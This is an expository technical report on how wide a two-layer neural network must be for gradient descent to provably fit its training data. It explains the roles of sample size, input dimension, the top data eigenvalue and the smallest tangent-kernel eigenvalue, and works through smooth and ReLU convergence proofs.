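# How wide a neural network must be for training to provably succeed: the role of sample size, input dimension and data spectrum

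## The network, the guarantee and the quantities that set the width

A neural network is a function built from many simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units, and the width of a layer is the number of hidden units in it. Training means choosing the weights, usually by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that most quickly reduces the error on a set of labelled examples.

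The error is not a convex function of the weights, so classical optimisation theory does not rule out gradient descent stalling at a bad set of weights. In practice, gradient descent often reaches zero training error, even on random labels. Since 2018, researchers have partly explained this by proving that gradient descent fits the training examples exactly if the network is wide enough. The theorems differ enormously in the width they require. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du et al., 2018) requires a width of order n⁶ for n training points, times further factors that depend on the data. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) requires only order log n, for high-dimensional inputs with little correlation between them. For a thousand training points, n⁶ is 10¹⁸ and log n is about 7.

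### The network and its training

Most of these theorems concern a network with one hidden layer, which the literature calls a two-layer network because it has two layers of weights:

f(x) = Σ_r v_r φ(w_r·x), with r running from 1 to m.

The input x has d coordinates. Hidden unit r has a weight vector w_r, also with d coordinates, and a single output weight v_r. The activation function is φ. The two activations that matter most here are the rectified linear unit (ReLU), φ(z) = max(0, z), and softplus, φ(z) = log(1 + e^z), a smoothed version of ReLU. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, while the slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1. This difference matters because the proofs have to track how the slopes change as the weights move.

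The training set consists of n inputs x_i with labels y_i, and every input has length 1 unless stated otherwise. Gradient descent lowers the squared loss

L(W) = ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)²,

where W stands for all the vectors w_r together. Du and colleagues draw each coordinate of each w_r from a standard normal distribution, set each v_r to +1/√m or −1/√m at random, and then train only W. Freezing the output weights simplifies the algebra, but the loss remains non-convex in W. The network has no bias terms. That costs little, since a constant extra coordinate in every input does the same job.

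In this report, m is always the width and n the sample size, but symbols vary from paper to paper. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, write k for the width. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, writes p for the width and m for the number of training points, so the bounds in that paper are easy to misread.

### What a training guarantee promises

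The theorem of Du and colleagues set the pattern for many later ones. It assumes that no two inputs are parallel and that the labels stay below some constant in absolute value. It also involves a positive number λ0, defined below, which depends on the inputs but not on the labels. If the width is at least a constant times n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³), and the step size η is a small enough multiple of λ0/n², then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random initial weights

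‖u(k) − y‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0/2)^k ‖u(0) − y‖²

for every step k. Here u(k) is the list of the network's n outputs on the training inputs after k steps, and y is the list of labels. The error therefore shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step and tends to zero. Cutting the squared error to a fraction ε of its starting value takes on the order of (n²/λ0²) log(1/ε) steps at the largest permitted step size.

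The failure probability δ covers only unlucky initial weights. Lowering it from 10% to 1% multiplies the width this theorem requires by a thousand. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability inequalities to keep the proof clean, and they expected sharper ones to improve the bound.

The labels are restricted only in size, so they may follow a sensible rule or be random. The inputs must meet some condition, because a data set that gives the same input two different labels cannot be fit exactly at any width. Some theorems rule out parallel inputs, some assume λ0 > 0 directly, and others assume a minimum separation Δ, the smallest distance between two training inputs. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also include the distance from each input to the negative of every other input. A width that suffices for every data set meeting a mild condition of this kind is a worst-case bound.

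A training guarantee that covers random labels cannot also promise accuracy on new data, because such labels contain no pattern to learn. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) gave a separate argument for accuracy. They showed that for sufficiently wide ReLU networks, the expected error on new inputs is at most √(2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n) plus a smaller term, where y is the vector of training labels and H is the n by n matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is λ0. The first term depends heavily on the labels but not on the width. In tests on two classes of images from each of MNIST and CIFAR, both this term and the measured error on new images rose as the researchers replaced more of the true labels with random ones.

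### Width, parameter count and orders of growth

With the output weights frozen, the network has md trainable weights, d for each hidden unit. Fitting the data exactly means solving n equations in md unknowns, so simple counting suggests md ≥ n, or m ≥ n/d. This count has some theoretical support. Du and colleagues cite a 2016 result of Soudry and Carmon that when md ≥ n, every local minimum at which the loss is differentiable has zero training error. But a ReLU network's loss is not differentiable everywhere, and the result does not show that gradient descent avoids ending at a point where it isn't.

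For softplus networks and inputs drawn uniformly at random from the unit sphere, with n between d and a constant times d², Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved that a parameter count of md ≥ Cn² suffices for some constant C. In their experiments on random data, training succeeded once md was slightly larger than n. If n = 10,000 and d = 1,000, then ignoring constants, md ≥ n requires 10 hidden units, md ≥ n² requires 100,000, and m ≥ n⁶ requires 10²⁴.

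Bounds on width are usually stated without their constants. The notation m = Ω(g) means that m is at least some constant times g, and m = O(g) means that it is at most some constant times g. A tilde, as in Ω̃(g), means that powers of logarithms are also omitted. In a training guarantee, Ω describes a sufficient width, so a much narrower network may train just as well. This differs from much of computer science, where Ω gives a lower bound on what a task requires.

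The hidden constants can be large. Zhu wrote out a guarantee for smooth activations in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, which required making every constant explicit. For 16 points in 8 dimensions and the S-shaped activation tanh, the theorem requires at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ hidden units, depending on the draw of the points. The growth law, n⁴/λ0⁴ for labels of size 1, gives only about 10¹⁰ for such data, so the constant multiplies the required width by several hundred thousand.

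### The data matrix and its top eigenvalue

Stack the n inputs as the rows of a matrix X. The top data eigenvalue Λ is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, which equals the squared spectral norm of X. It has a direct geometric meaning:

Λ = the maximum, over directions u of length 1, of Σ_i (u·x_i)².

Λ is large when many inputs lie close to a single line through the origin, and small when they spread over all directions.

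*Benefits of Jointly Training Autoencoders* (Nguyen, Wong and Hegde, 2019) writes λ_n for Λ, the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, and the caption of a table of bounds calls it the largest eigenvalue of "the covariance matrix". This name can mislead, because a sample covariance matrix subtracts the mean and divides by n, and XᵀX does neither. Even without subtracting the mean, the sample covariance (1/n)XᵀX has top eigenvalue Λ/n. One bound in the table is proportional to nΛ³/λ0⁴, so substituting Λ/n for Λ gives a width that is too small by a factor of n³, which is a billion for a thousand data points.

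For inputs of length 1, Λ always satisfies

max(1, n/d) ≤ Λ ≤ n.

The eigenvalues of XᵀX are non-negative and sum to its trace, which is the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs, n. No eigenvalue can exceed this sum, so Λ ≤ n. The rank of XᵀX is at most min(n, d), so at most that many eigenvalues are non-zero. The largest is at least the average of the non-zero eigenvalues, so Λ ≥ n/min(n, d) = max(1, n/d).

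Λ can reach both ends of its range. It is at the lower end in two cases. If n ≤ d and the inputs are mutually perpendicular, then Λ = 1. If n > d and the inputs spread evenly, so that every direction u gives the same sum of squares, then Λ = n/d. The corners of a regular polygon centred at the origin are an example in the plane. Inputs with independent Gaussian coordinates come within a constant factor of the lower end, as Nguyen and colleagues note. At the upper end, n copies of the same point give Λ = n, and n nearly identical points come close.

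Λ can be near the upper end of its range even for real data that doesn't look degenerate. Choosing u along the mean of the inputs shows that Λ ≥ cn, where c is the average of x_i·x_j over all pairs, including each point with itself. Images stored as non-negative pixel intensities never have negative inner products, so Λ grows in proportion to n unless most pairs are almost perpendicular.

The separation Δ measures something different from Λ. Adding an input of length 1 raises Λ by at most 1, but it reduces Δ almost to zero if the new input nearly duplicates an existing one.

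### The tangent kernel and the error equation

The remaining quantity, λ0, comes from asking how the network's outputs move during training. Let u_i = f(x_i) be the output on input i, and let ∇u_i be its gradient with respect to all the trainable weights. The tangent kernel is the n by n matrix K with entries

K_ij = ∇u_i·∇u_j = (x_i·x_j) Σ_r v_r² φ′(w_r·x_i) φ′(w_r·x_j).

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel under that name and proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width.

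To derive the error equation, replace the discrete steps of gradient descent by a continuous flow, in which the weights move at velocity −∇L = Σ_j (y_j − u_j)∇u_j. By the chain rule, the rate of change of u_i is the inner product of ∇u_i with this velocity. That gives du_i/dt = Σ_j K_ij (y_j − u_j), or for all training points at once

du/dt = K(y − u).

Write e = y − u for the vector of errors. Then

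d‖e‖²/dt = −2eᵀKe ≤ −2λ_min(K)‖e‖²,

where λ_min(K) is the smallest eigenvalue of K. Define λ0 as the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel averaged over the random initial weights, with output weights scaled so that Σ_r v_r² = 1. If λ_min(K) stays above λ0/2 throughout training, the inequality becomes d‖e‖²/dt ≤ −λ0‖e‖², and therefore

‖e(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λ0 t) ‖e(0)‖².

So a positive λ0 gives exponential convergence, as long as the kernel stays close enough to its average. With enough hidden units, the kernel starts near its average and stays there because the weights barely move during training. This is called the kernel regime, or lazy training. Convergence to zero error is much harder to prove outside this regime. The main theorem of *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) does not require the kernel regime, but it proves only that gradient descent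 gets near a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and the network may not fit the data there.

The exponent depends on conventions and on the proof. The lecture notes of Du and Rangarajan (2022), *Global convergence of Gradient Descent*, average the loss over the n examples instead of summing it, which slows convergence by a factor of n. Zhu's theorem has e^(−λ0 t/2) because his proof retains a smaller fraction of λ0. Zhu also proves that the continuous flow exists and is unique, which informal proofs usually assume.

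The guarantee depends on the smallest eigenvalue of K because it must hold for every possible label vector, including those for which training is slowest. When K is nearly constant, the error along each eigenvector shrinks at a rate set by the corresponding eigenvalue. Arora and colleagues found that the true labels of their MNIST and CIFAR images lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, so training on them is fast, while random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. If K had a zero eigenvalue and never changed, the error along that eigenvector would never shrink. Since K is a matrix of inner products between n vectors with md coordinates each, it can be invertible only if the parameter count md is at least n.

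For the ReLU the average kernel has a closed form. The slope φ′ is 1 when a unit is active and 0 when it is not, so K_ij is x_i·x_j times the share of hidden units active on both inputs. If the angle between the inputs is α, a random direction w has a positive inner product with both of them with probability (π − α)/(2π). The average kernel therefore has entries

(x_i·x_j)(π − arccos(x_i·x_j))/(2π).

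Every diagonal entry is ½, so the eigenvalues average ½ and the smallest, λ0, cannot exceed ½. Du and colleagues proved that λ0 is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel, but positivity alone does not determine how small λ0 can be.

### Three points in the plane

For example, with n = 3 and d = 2, the data could be three points spaced 120° apart on the unit circle. Each pair has inner product −½. The points form an equilateral triangle, so Λ takes its minimum value, n/d = 3/2.

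A random direction has a positive inner product with two given corners with probability 60/360 = 1/6. The off-diagonal entries of the average ReLU kernel are therefore −½ × 1/6 = −1/12, and the matrix is

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/2 | −1/12 | −1/12 |
| x₂ | −1/12 | 1/2 | −1/12 |
| x₃ | −1/12 | −1/12 | 1/2 |

The vector (1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1/2 − 2/12 = 1/3. Every nonzero vector whose entries sum to zero is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1/2 + 1/12 = 7/12. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore λ0 = 1/3.

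The ReLU network fits the labels (1, 1, 1) most slowly, and fits labels such as (1, −1, 0) faster. A linear model f(x) = w·x cannot fit (1, 1, 1), because the three points sum to zero and so its three outputs must also sum to zero.

If the points are moved closer together, to angles of −10°, 0° and 10°, the sum of squares is largest in the direction of the middle point, and Λ = 1 + 2cos²(10°) ≈ 2.94, close to its maximum of 3. The off-diagonal kernel entries become about 0.465 for neighbouring points and 0.418 for the outer pair. The smallest eigenvalue falls to about 0.019, with an eigenvector close to (1, −2, 1), so the hardest labels are now those that alternate in sign from one point to the next.

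Both arrangements have the same n and d. From the first to the second, Λ slightly less than doubles, while λ0 falls by a factor of about 18. With a width bound proportional to 1/λ0⁴, the drop in λ0 alone multiplies the required number of hidden units by about 100,000.

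## From a stable kernel to a width bound: smooth activations

The error shrinks exponentially as long as the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel K stays above λ0/2. To get a width out of this, one has to know how far the weights travel before the error is gone, and how much K can change over that distance. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi worked out both for activations with bounded first and second derivatives, such as softplus. They proved that training succeeds with high probability once

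m ≥ C·nΛ/λ0².

The constant C depends on the activation and, weakly, on the failure probability. The ReLU has no second derivative at zero, and the bound for it rises to nΛ³/λ0⁴.

The proof combines estimates for the network with a general theorem on least-squares problems from Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018). The theorem is not specific to neural networks, so the width enters the proof only through the estimates.

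### A theorem about the Jacobian

The Jacobian J is the n by md matrix whose ith row is ∇u_i, the gradient of the network's output on input i. The tangent kernel is K = JJᵀ, so the singular values of J are the square roots of the eigenvalues of K. With e = y − u for the errors, as before, the gradient of the loss is −Jᵀe. If the smallest singular value of J is at least α, then

‖Jᵀe‖ ≥ α‖e‖,

so the gradient vanishes only where the error does. Gradient descent cannot stall anywhere in a region where this inequality holds, even if the loss is non-convex there.

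The theorem needs two more numbers. One is β, an upper bound on the largest singular value of J. The other is L (from here on no longer the loss), which bounds how fast J changes with the weights:

‖J(W) − J(W′)‖ ≤ L‖W − W′‖.

The left side is the largest singular value of the difference. The right side uses the Euclidean distance between two settings of the weights, with all md weights written as one vector.

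Suppose the singular values of J lie between α and β at all weights within a distance R = 4‖e(0)‖/α of the initial ones, where e(0) is the initial error. Then gradient descent with a step size η of at most 1/(2β²), or less if L is large, satisfies

‖e(k)‖² ≤ (1 − ηα²/2)^k ‖e(0)‖²

for every step k, and the weights never leave this ball.

For a neural network, the singular values are easy to estimate at the random initial weights and hard to estimate everywhere in a ball. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi therefore ask for twice as much at the start: a smallest singular value of at least 2α. Moving the weights by a distance R changes J by at most LR, which lowers each singular value by at most LR. If LR ≤ α, the smallest singular value is still at least α throughout the ball. Substituting R = 4‖e(0)‖/α turns LR ≤ α into

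α²/(4L) ≥ ‖e(0)‖.

The width must meet this condition. α appears in it twice because, when α is small, the weights may have to travel further and J must change less along the way.

Other papers use the same ingredients. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) gives conditions on L and the singular values of J under which the weights stay close, at all times, to those of a linearised model, in which J is frozen at its initial value. Gradient flow on the linearised model ends at the zero-error weights nearest to the initial weights. *Stronger Convergence Results for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) builds on the ball of radius 4‖e(0)‖/α and the estimates for one hidden layer to study deeper networks.

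### Why the weights stay in the ball

The argument looks circular. The error shrinks because the weights are in the ball, and the weights stay in the ball because the error shrinks. A short calculation in continuous time resolves this. When the weights follow the gradient flow, they move at speed ‖Jᵀe‖, and the error equation du/dt = Ke gives

d‖e‖/dt = −‖Jᵀe‖²/‖e‖ = −(‖Jᵀe‖/‖e‖) × speed ≤ −α × speed.

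Inside the ball, the error norm therefore falls by at least α for each unit of distance the weights travel. It starts at ‖e(0)‖ and cannot fall below zero, so the whole path is at most ‖e(0)‖/α long. The ball's radius is four times this length, so the weights never leave it.

Gradient descent takes steps of finite length, which makes the exchange less favourable. For discrete steps, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi track the quantity

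‖e(k)‖ + (α/4) × (distance travelled up to step k)

and show that it never increases. The factor 4 has two sources. The change of J within a single step can cost half of the exchange rate α, and the overshoot of a step of size 1/(2β²) can cost another quarter. With smaller steps the losses fade, and the path length again approaches ‖e(0)‖/α, at the price of slower training.

A cruder argument bounds the path length by integrating the exponential decay. The speed is at most β‖e‖ and the error falls at least as fast as e^(−α²t), so the path length is at most β‖e(0)‖/α², which is β/α times the bound above. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) has a convergence theorem with a condition of this weaker form. For the squared loss, it requires the initial output to be no larger than α³/(32βL), where α and β are the smallest and largest singular values of the initial Jacobian. Compared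 with α²/(4L), this has an extra factor of α/β.

The radius of the ball cannot shrink by more than a constant factor if the guarantee is to cover every label vector. Since J has no singular value above β, the outputs change by at most β per unit of distance, so any weights with zero error lie at least ‖e(0)‖/β from the start. The path the theorem allows for is longer than this minimum by a factor of β/α. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi use examples from linear regression to show that the distance needed depends on the labels. The weights need to travel only ‖e(0)‖/β if the labels point along the strongest singular direction of J, but ‖e(0)‖/α if they point along the weakest, and a guarantee for all labels must allow for the longer distance.

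### Estimates for the network

We still need α, β, L and the initial error for a two-layer network with random weights. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi set half of the output weights to +‖y‖/√(mn) and the other half to −‖y‖/√(mn), and train only the hidden weights. For labels of typical size 1, ‖y‖ is √n and the output weights are ±1/√m, as in Du and colleagues' paper. Let B be a bound on both |φ′| and |φ″|, which can be 1 for softplus.

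**Initial error.** With equal numbers of positive and negative output weights, the average activation cancels. What remains is random fluctuation, and the variance of the output on each input is at most B²‖y‖²/n. Over n inputs this adds up to an output vector of length about B‖y‖ or less. More precisely, for any s > 0,

‖e(0)‖ ≤ (1 + (1 + s)B)‖y‖

with probability at least 1 − e^(−s²n/(2Λ)).

**Smallest singular value.** Averaged over the random weights, K has smallest eigenvalue ‖y‖²λ0/n. The actual K is a sum of m independent random matrices, one for each hidden unit, and none of them has an eigenvalue above B²‖y‖²Λ/(mn). A standard inequality for such sums, the matrix Chernoff bound, shows that the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least half its average value, with probability at least 1 − 1/n, once

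m ≥ 20B²(Λ/λ0) log n.

The smallest singular value of J is then at least ‖y‖√(λ0/(2n)). Setting this equal to 2α gives α² = ‖y‖²λ0/(8n).

**Rate of change.** If the weight vector of unit r moves by δ_r, the slope of that unit on input i changes by at most B|δ_r·x_i|. Summing the squares over all inputs gives at most B²Λ‖δ_r‖², directly from the definition of Λ. Each slope enters J multiplied by an output weight of size ‖y‖/√(mn), and so

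L = B‖y‖√Λ/√(mn).

Λ depends on the geometry of the inputs. If they all lie close to one line, moving a hidden unit's weights along that line changes the unit's slope on all n inputs at once, whereas if they are mutually perpendicular, the effect of a move of the same length is spread across them.

A similar calculation bounds the largest singular value of J at any weights whatever, which supplies β.

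| Quantity | Estimate | With labels of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial error ‖e(0)‖ | at most (1 + (1 + s)B)‖y‖ | order √n |
| α² | ‖y‖²λ0/(8n) | λ0/8 |
| β² | B²‖y‖²Λ/n | B²Λ |
| L | B‖y‖√Λ/√(mn) | B√(Λ/m) |

Only L depends on the width. The radius R = 4‖e(0)‖/α is of order √(n/λ0) at any width, so adding hidden units does not shorten the path. But each unit in a wider network has a smaller output weight, so the same total movement changes J less.

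### The algebra

Putting the estimates into the left side of the condition gives

α²/(4L) = [‖y‖²λ0/(8n)] × [√(mn)/(4B‖y‖√Λ)] = ‖y‖ × λ0√m/(32B√(nΛ)).

This must be at least the initial error, (1 + (1 + s)B)‖y‖. The length of the label vector cancels, which leaves

√m ≥ 32B(1 + (1 + s)B) × √(nΛ)/λ0,

and squaring both sides gives m ≥ C·nΛ/λ0², with C = [32B(1 + (1 + s)B)]².

Each factor has a definite origin:

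- The factor n comes from the initial error. There are n outputs, each wrong by about the size of a label, so the error vector has length of order √n. In the scaling of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, this √n sits in the output weights instead, but it has the same origin.
- The factor Λ comes from L, that is, from how many slopes one move can change.
- In √m the factor is 1/λ0. Half of it, 1/√λ0, comes from the length of the path, and the other 1/√λ0 from the amount by which J may change.

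Every factor then appears squared, because L falls only as 1/√m. Making J change half as fast takes four times as many hidden units.

An extra data point raises n, cannot lower Λ and cannot raise λ0. The bound therefore grows faster than it would through n alone, unless Λ and λ0 both stay the same.

For softplus with s = 1, the constant is C = 96², or about 9,200. If, for example, n = 1,000, Λ = 10 and λ0 = 0.05, then nΛ/λ0² is 4 million, and with the constant the theorem requires about 37 billion hidden units. This requirement is partly loose because the second derivative of softplus never exceeds ¼, and using ¼ instead of 1 in L cuts the required width by a factor of 16.

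In the same example, the matrix Chernoff bound shows that about 28,000 hidden units are enough to make J well conditioned at the random initial weights. Keeping J well conditioned while the weights move raises the width bound by a factor of more than a million.

Earlier guarantees for smooth activations required a width that grows as n⁴/λ0⁴, as does Zhu's computer-checked theorem. In the example, n⁴/λ0⁴ is about 10¹⁷, while nΛ/λ0² is 4 million. Much of the improvement comes from the sharper estimate of L and from the exchange between error and distance. With the cruder path bound β‖e(0)‖/α², the same substitution would give nΛ²/λ0³, which is larger than nΛ/λ0² by a factor of Λ/λ0, or 200 in the example. If the weights needed only the shortest conceivable path, ‖e(0)‖/β, the required width would fall to order n/λ0, but this is not achievable for arbitrary labels, for the reason given above.

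Reducing the failure probability requires much less extra width here than in the theorem of Du and colleagues. In the bound of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, the adjustable part of the failure probability is e^(−s²n/(2Λ)). Even in the worst case, Λ = n, lowering it from 10% to 1% raises s only from about 2.1 to 3.0 and multiplies the width for softplus by about 1.5 instead of 1,000.

### Stating the bound without λ0

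Computing λ0 requires an average over random weights, so Oymak and Soltanolkotabi state their main theorem with a simpler quantity. They form the n by n matrix with entries (x_i·x_j)² and prove that

λ0 ≥ μ² × (smallest eigenvalue of this matrix),

where μ is the average of gφ′(g) for a standard normal g. For softplus, μ is about 0.207. The three points spaced 120° apart on the unit circle give a feel for the loss. Their squared inner products are 1 on the diagonal and ¼ elsewhere, so the smallest eigenvalue is ¾ and the inequality gives λ0 ≥ 0.032. The true value for softplus is about 0.065.

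The width bound contains 1/λ0², so with this inequality μ enters to the fourth power and contributes a factor of about 540 for softplus. The matrix of squared inner products becomes singular when n exceeds d(d + 1)/2, the number of distinct products of two coordinates, and the simpler theorem then gives no width bound. In that case, higher powers of the inner products can replace the squares.

### When the Jacobian needs no protection

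The proof uses width only to keep the smallest singular value of J away from zero. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi show that no minimum width is needed when the n ≤ d inputs are linearly independent and the activation's slope is at least some γ > 0 everywhere. With output weights scaled so that Σ_r v_r² = 1, the smallest singular value of J is at least γ times the smallest singular value of X, whatever the hidden weights are. Gradient descent therefore reaches zero error from any starting point and at any width, even with a single hidden unit.

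Softplus does not qualify, because its slope tends to zero for very negative arguments, but the mixture (1 − γ)φ(z) + γz qualifies for any γ between 0 and 1. The result is limited, because a linear model can already fit any labels when there are n ≤ d linearly independent inputs. When n > d, X has rank at most d, so the lower bound on J is zero and the proof has to rely on width instead.

### How Λ slows training

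Λ also sets the speed. The general theorem shrinks the squared error by a factor of 1 − ηα²/2 per step, with a step size of at most 1/(2β²). At the largest permitted step the factor is 1 − α²/(4β²), and the estimates for α² and β² turn this into

1 − λ0/(32B²Λ).

So the number of steps needed to cut the squared error to a fraction ε of its starting value is of order (Λ/λ0) log(1/ε). (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi attach this factor to the error itself instead of its square. Their proof gives it for the square, which changes only the constant.)

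In the continuous flow, λ0 alone sets the rate at which the error decays. Λ matters only when the steps are discrete, because the top eigenvalue of K then limits the step size. A longer step would overshoot along the top eigenvector and make the error there grow. The error along the bottom eigenvector therefore shrinks slowly, since the steps are far too short for that direction.

For softplus, this slowdown occurs in training itself, not only in the proof's bound. The average slope of softplus over a standard normal argument is ½, and the estimates of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi imply that the top eigenvalue of the averaged kernel lies between Λ/4 and Λ when the output weights are scaled to Σ_r v_r² = 1. A stable step size is at most 2 divided by the top eigenvalue. So while the kernel stays nearly constant, each step with a fixed, stable step size multiplies the error along the bottom eigenvector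 by at least 1 − 8λ0/Λ. Better constants are possible, but the dependence on Λ/λ0 will remain for the hardest labels.

Even so, Λ/λ0 is smaller than the n²/λ0² in Du and colleagues' step count by a factor of at least n/λ0, because Λ is at most n.

A larger Λ increases both the sufficient width and the number of training steps. For fixed n and λ0, each grows by a factor of about d when the inputs go from evenly spread (Λ = n/d) to bunched around one line (Λ close to n). Computation per step is proportional to width, so by these bounds total computation grows by a factor of about d², or a million for d = 1,000. In practice, bunching the inputs usually also lowers λ0, which increases the total further.

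### The square root of the parameter count

When Λ is of order n/d and λ0 is of constant order, as for softplus networks and random points on the sphere, the bound m ≥ C·nΛ/λ0² becomes m ≥ Cn²/d, or

md ≥ Cn².

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi call this the typical requirement. It means that the square root of the number of trainable weights must exceed the number of data points by a constant factor. The body of the February 2019 version of their paper twice has "square" instead of "square root", but its formulas and abstract are right, and the later journal version corrects the wording. For n = 10,000, the true requirement is about 100 million weights, ignoring the constant. The misprinted condition would require only 100, far too few to fit 10,000 arbitrary labels.

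The rule md ≥ Cn² applies only when n is at least d. With fewer data points than dimensions, Λ cannot fall below 1, and the bound for well-spread inputs is m ≥ Cn. The parameter count md is then at least Cnd, which is more than Cn².

When md = n², training moves the weights a distance of order √n, while the initial weight vector has length about √(md) = n. The relative change is therefore of order 1/√n, which is on the order of 1% for 10,000 data points.

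### Stochastic gradient descent

In practice, training rarely uses the full gradient. Stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a few randomly chosen examples at each step, or from a single one in the version Oymak and Soltanolkotabi analyse. A step that improves the fit on one example can worsen it on others, so the total error can rise, and the sum of error and distance travelled no longer falls at every step.

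Oymak and Soltanolkotabi replace that sum with a more complicated function, which tracks the average distance from the weights to several points near the start. They control it with martingale methods, which apply to random sequences that do not increase on average. For example, if such a sequence is non-negative, the probability that it ever exceeds c times its starting value is at most 1/c. Similarly, if J is well conditioned in a ball of radius ν‖e(0)‖/α, where ν is at least 4, the weights stay in the ball forever with probability roughly 1 − 4/ν.

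A larger ball requires a wider network. The radius is ν/4 times that for full gradient descent, so L has to be smaller by a factor of ν/4 and the width larger by a factor of (ν/4)². A 90% chance of staying in the ball requires ν = 40 and thus 100 times the width. A 99% chance requires ν = 400 and 10,000 times the width. The journal version of the theorem added this extra width, which was missing from the February 2019 version. Very small steps would make staying in the ball much more likely, as Oymak and Soltanolkotabi note, but training would then be slow.

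On the event that the weights stay in the ball, each step shrinks the expected squared error by a factor of about 1 − cλ0²/(νnΛ), where c depends only on the activation. One pass through the data consists of n such steps and takes about as much computation as one full gradient step, so the factor n in the denominator does not meaningfully increase the total computation. Each pass makes less progress than a full gradient step, by a factor of order λ0/ν. If λ0 and ν are constants and Λ is of order n/d, both methods need on the order of (n/d) log(1/ε) passes through the data. If the weights leave the ball, the theorem does not bound them, and training may diverge.

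## Why ReLU networks need more width in the proofs

The bound m ≥ C·nΛ/λ0² for smooth activations relies on the number L, which limits how fast the Jacobian J changes as the weights move. No such number exists for a ReLU network. If w_r·x_i is barely positive, a tiny move of w_r can switch unit r off for input i and remove the whole block v_r x_i from the ith row of J, so the change in J divided by the distance moved has no upper limit.

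On any given input, random initial weights leave few units close enough to zero to switch after a small change in their weights. The ReLU proofs therefore bound how many units can switch when none of them moves far. Du and colleagues credit Li and Liang with observing, in 2018, that most units do not switch during training. Li and Liang's theorem requires more width for a smaller target error, so it does not guarantee zero error at any finite width. Du and colleagues count the switching units in a way that removes this dependence.

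### Counting the switches

With output weights ±1/√m, the kernel entry K_ij is x_i·x_j times the fraction of hidden units active on both inputs. Suppose no weight vector w_r moves farther than R from its initial value w_r(0). The inputs have length 1, so w_r·x_i changes by at most R, and unit r can switch between active and inactive for input i only if |w_r(0)·x_i| < R. Since w_r(0)·x_i is a standard normal variable, this has probability at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. With a million hidden units and R = 0.001, about 800 of them can switch for a given input.

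The entry K_ij changes only through units that turn on or off at x_i or x_j, so its expected absolute change is at most about 1.6R. Du and colleagues sum the absolute changes of all n² entries, and the expected sum is at most 1.6n²R. This sum bounds the spectral norm of the change in K, and therefore the drop in its smallest eigenvalue. By Markov's inequality, the sum exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ, so the drop is at most 1.6n²R/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

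A width of order (n²/λ0²) log(n/δ) is enough for K to start with a smallest eigenvalue of at least 3λ0/4. It can then lose another λ0/4, which allows

R = cδλ0/n²

for a small constant c. The count depends only on which units start near zero, so it covers every setting of the weights within distance R at once. The proof needs this, because the trained weights depend on the initial ones and are not a fresh random sample.

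### How far each unit moves

Under gradient flow, w_r moves at velocity v_r Σ_i e_i x_i, where the sum runs over the inputs on which unit r is active. Each input has length 1, so the speed is at most (1/√m) Σ_i |e_i|, which is at most √(n/m)‖e‖. While the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above λ0/2, ‖e‖ shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ0t/2). Integrating the speed over all time gives

distance moved by unit r ≤ 2√n‖e(0)‖/(√m λ0).

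(Du and colleagues omit the factor of 2 because they apply the squared error's decay rate to the error itself, which changes only the constant.) For labels of constant size, ‖e(0)‖ is of order √n, so each unit moves by at most about n/(√m λ0).

If this distance is less than R, no unit can be the first to reach distance R, because the kernel is well conditioned until then and the bound applies. Solving for the width gives

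m ≥ C·n⁵‖e(0)‖²/(λ0⁴δ²).

Du and colleagues apply Markov's inequality again to bound ‖e(0)‖² by a constant times n/δ, and arrive at a required width of order n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³). Two of the three powers of 1/δ come from the switch count, because R enters squared, and the third comes from the initial error.

The constants are large here too. For the three points spaced 120° apart, with λ0 = 1/3 and labels ±1, this argument requires about 14 billion hidden units if each bound from Markov's inequality is allowed to fail with probability 10%.

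Gradient descent with finite steps needs one more estimate, because a single step can move a unit's input across zero, where the ReLU's slope changes. For each input, Du and colleagues separate the units that cannot switch within distance R from those that can, and treat the contribution of those that can as an error term. With a step size of order λ0/n², the error terms stay small enough, and the required width keeps the same order.

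Their experiment used 1,000 random inputs on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, with random labels. As they widened the network, a smaller share of units switched and the largest distance any unit moved fell, as the proof predicts.

### Two factors behind the exponent

The argument has two places where a sharper estimate would help. Let a be a number such that every unit moves at speed at most a‖e‖/√m, and let b be a number such that the kernel stays well conditioned while no unit moves farther than a constant times λ0/b. Leaving aside δ and logarithms, the same steps then give

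m ≥ C·n a²b²/λ0⁴.

The factor n comes from the initial error. Du and colleagues have a = √n and b = n², hence n⁶.

Their value of a is pessimistic. Replacing the length of Σ_i e_i x_i by Σ_i |e_i| amounts to assuming that all the inputs push the unit in the same direction. By the definition of Λ, the length is at most √Λ‖e‖. Leaving out the inputs on which the unit is inactive only sets some of the e_i to zero, so the inequality still holds. With a = √Λ, the width becomes

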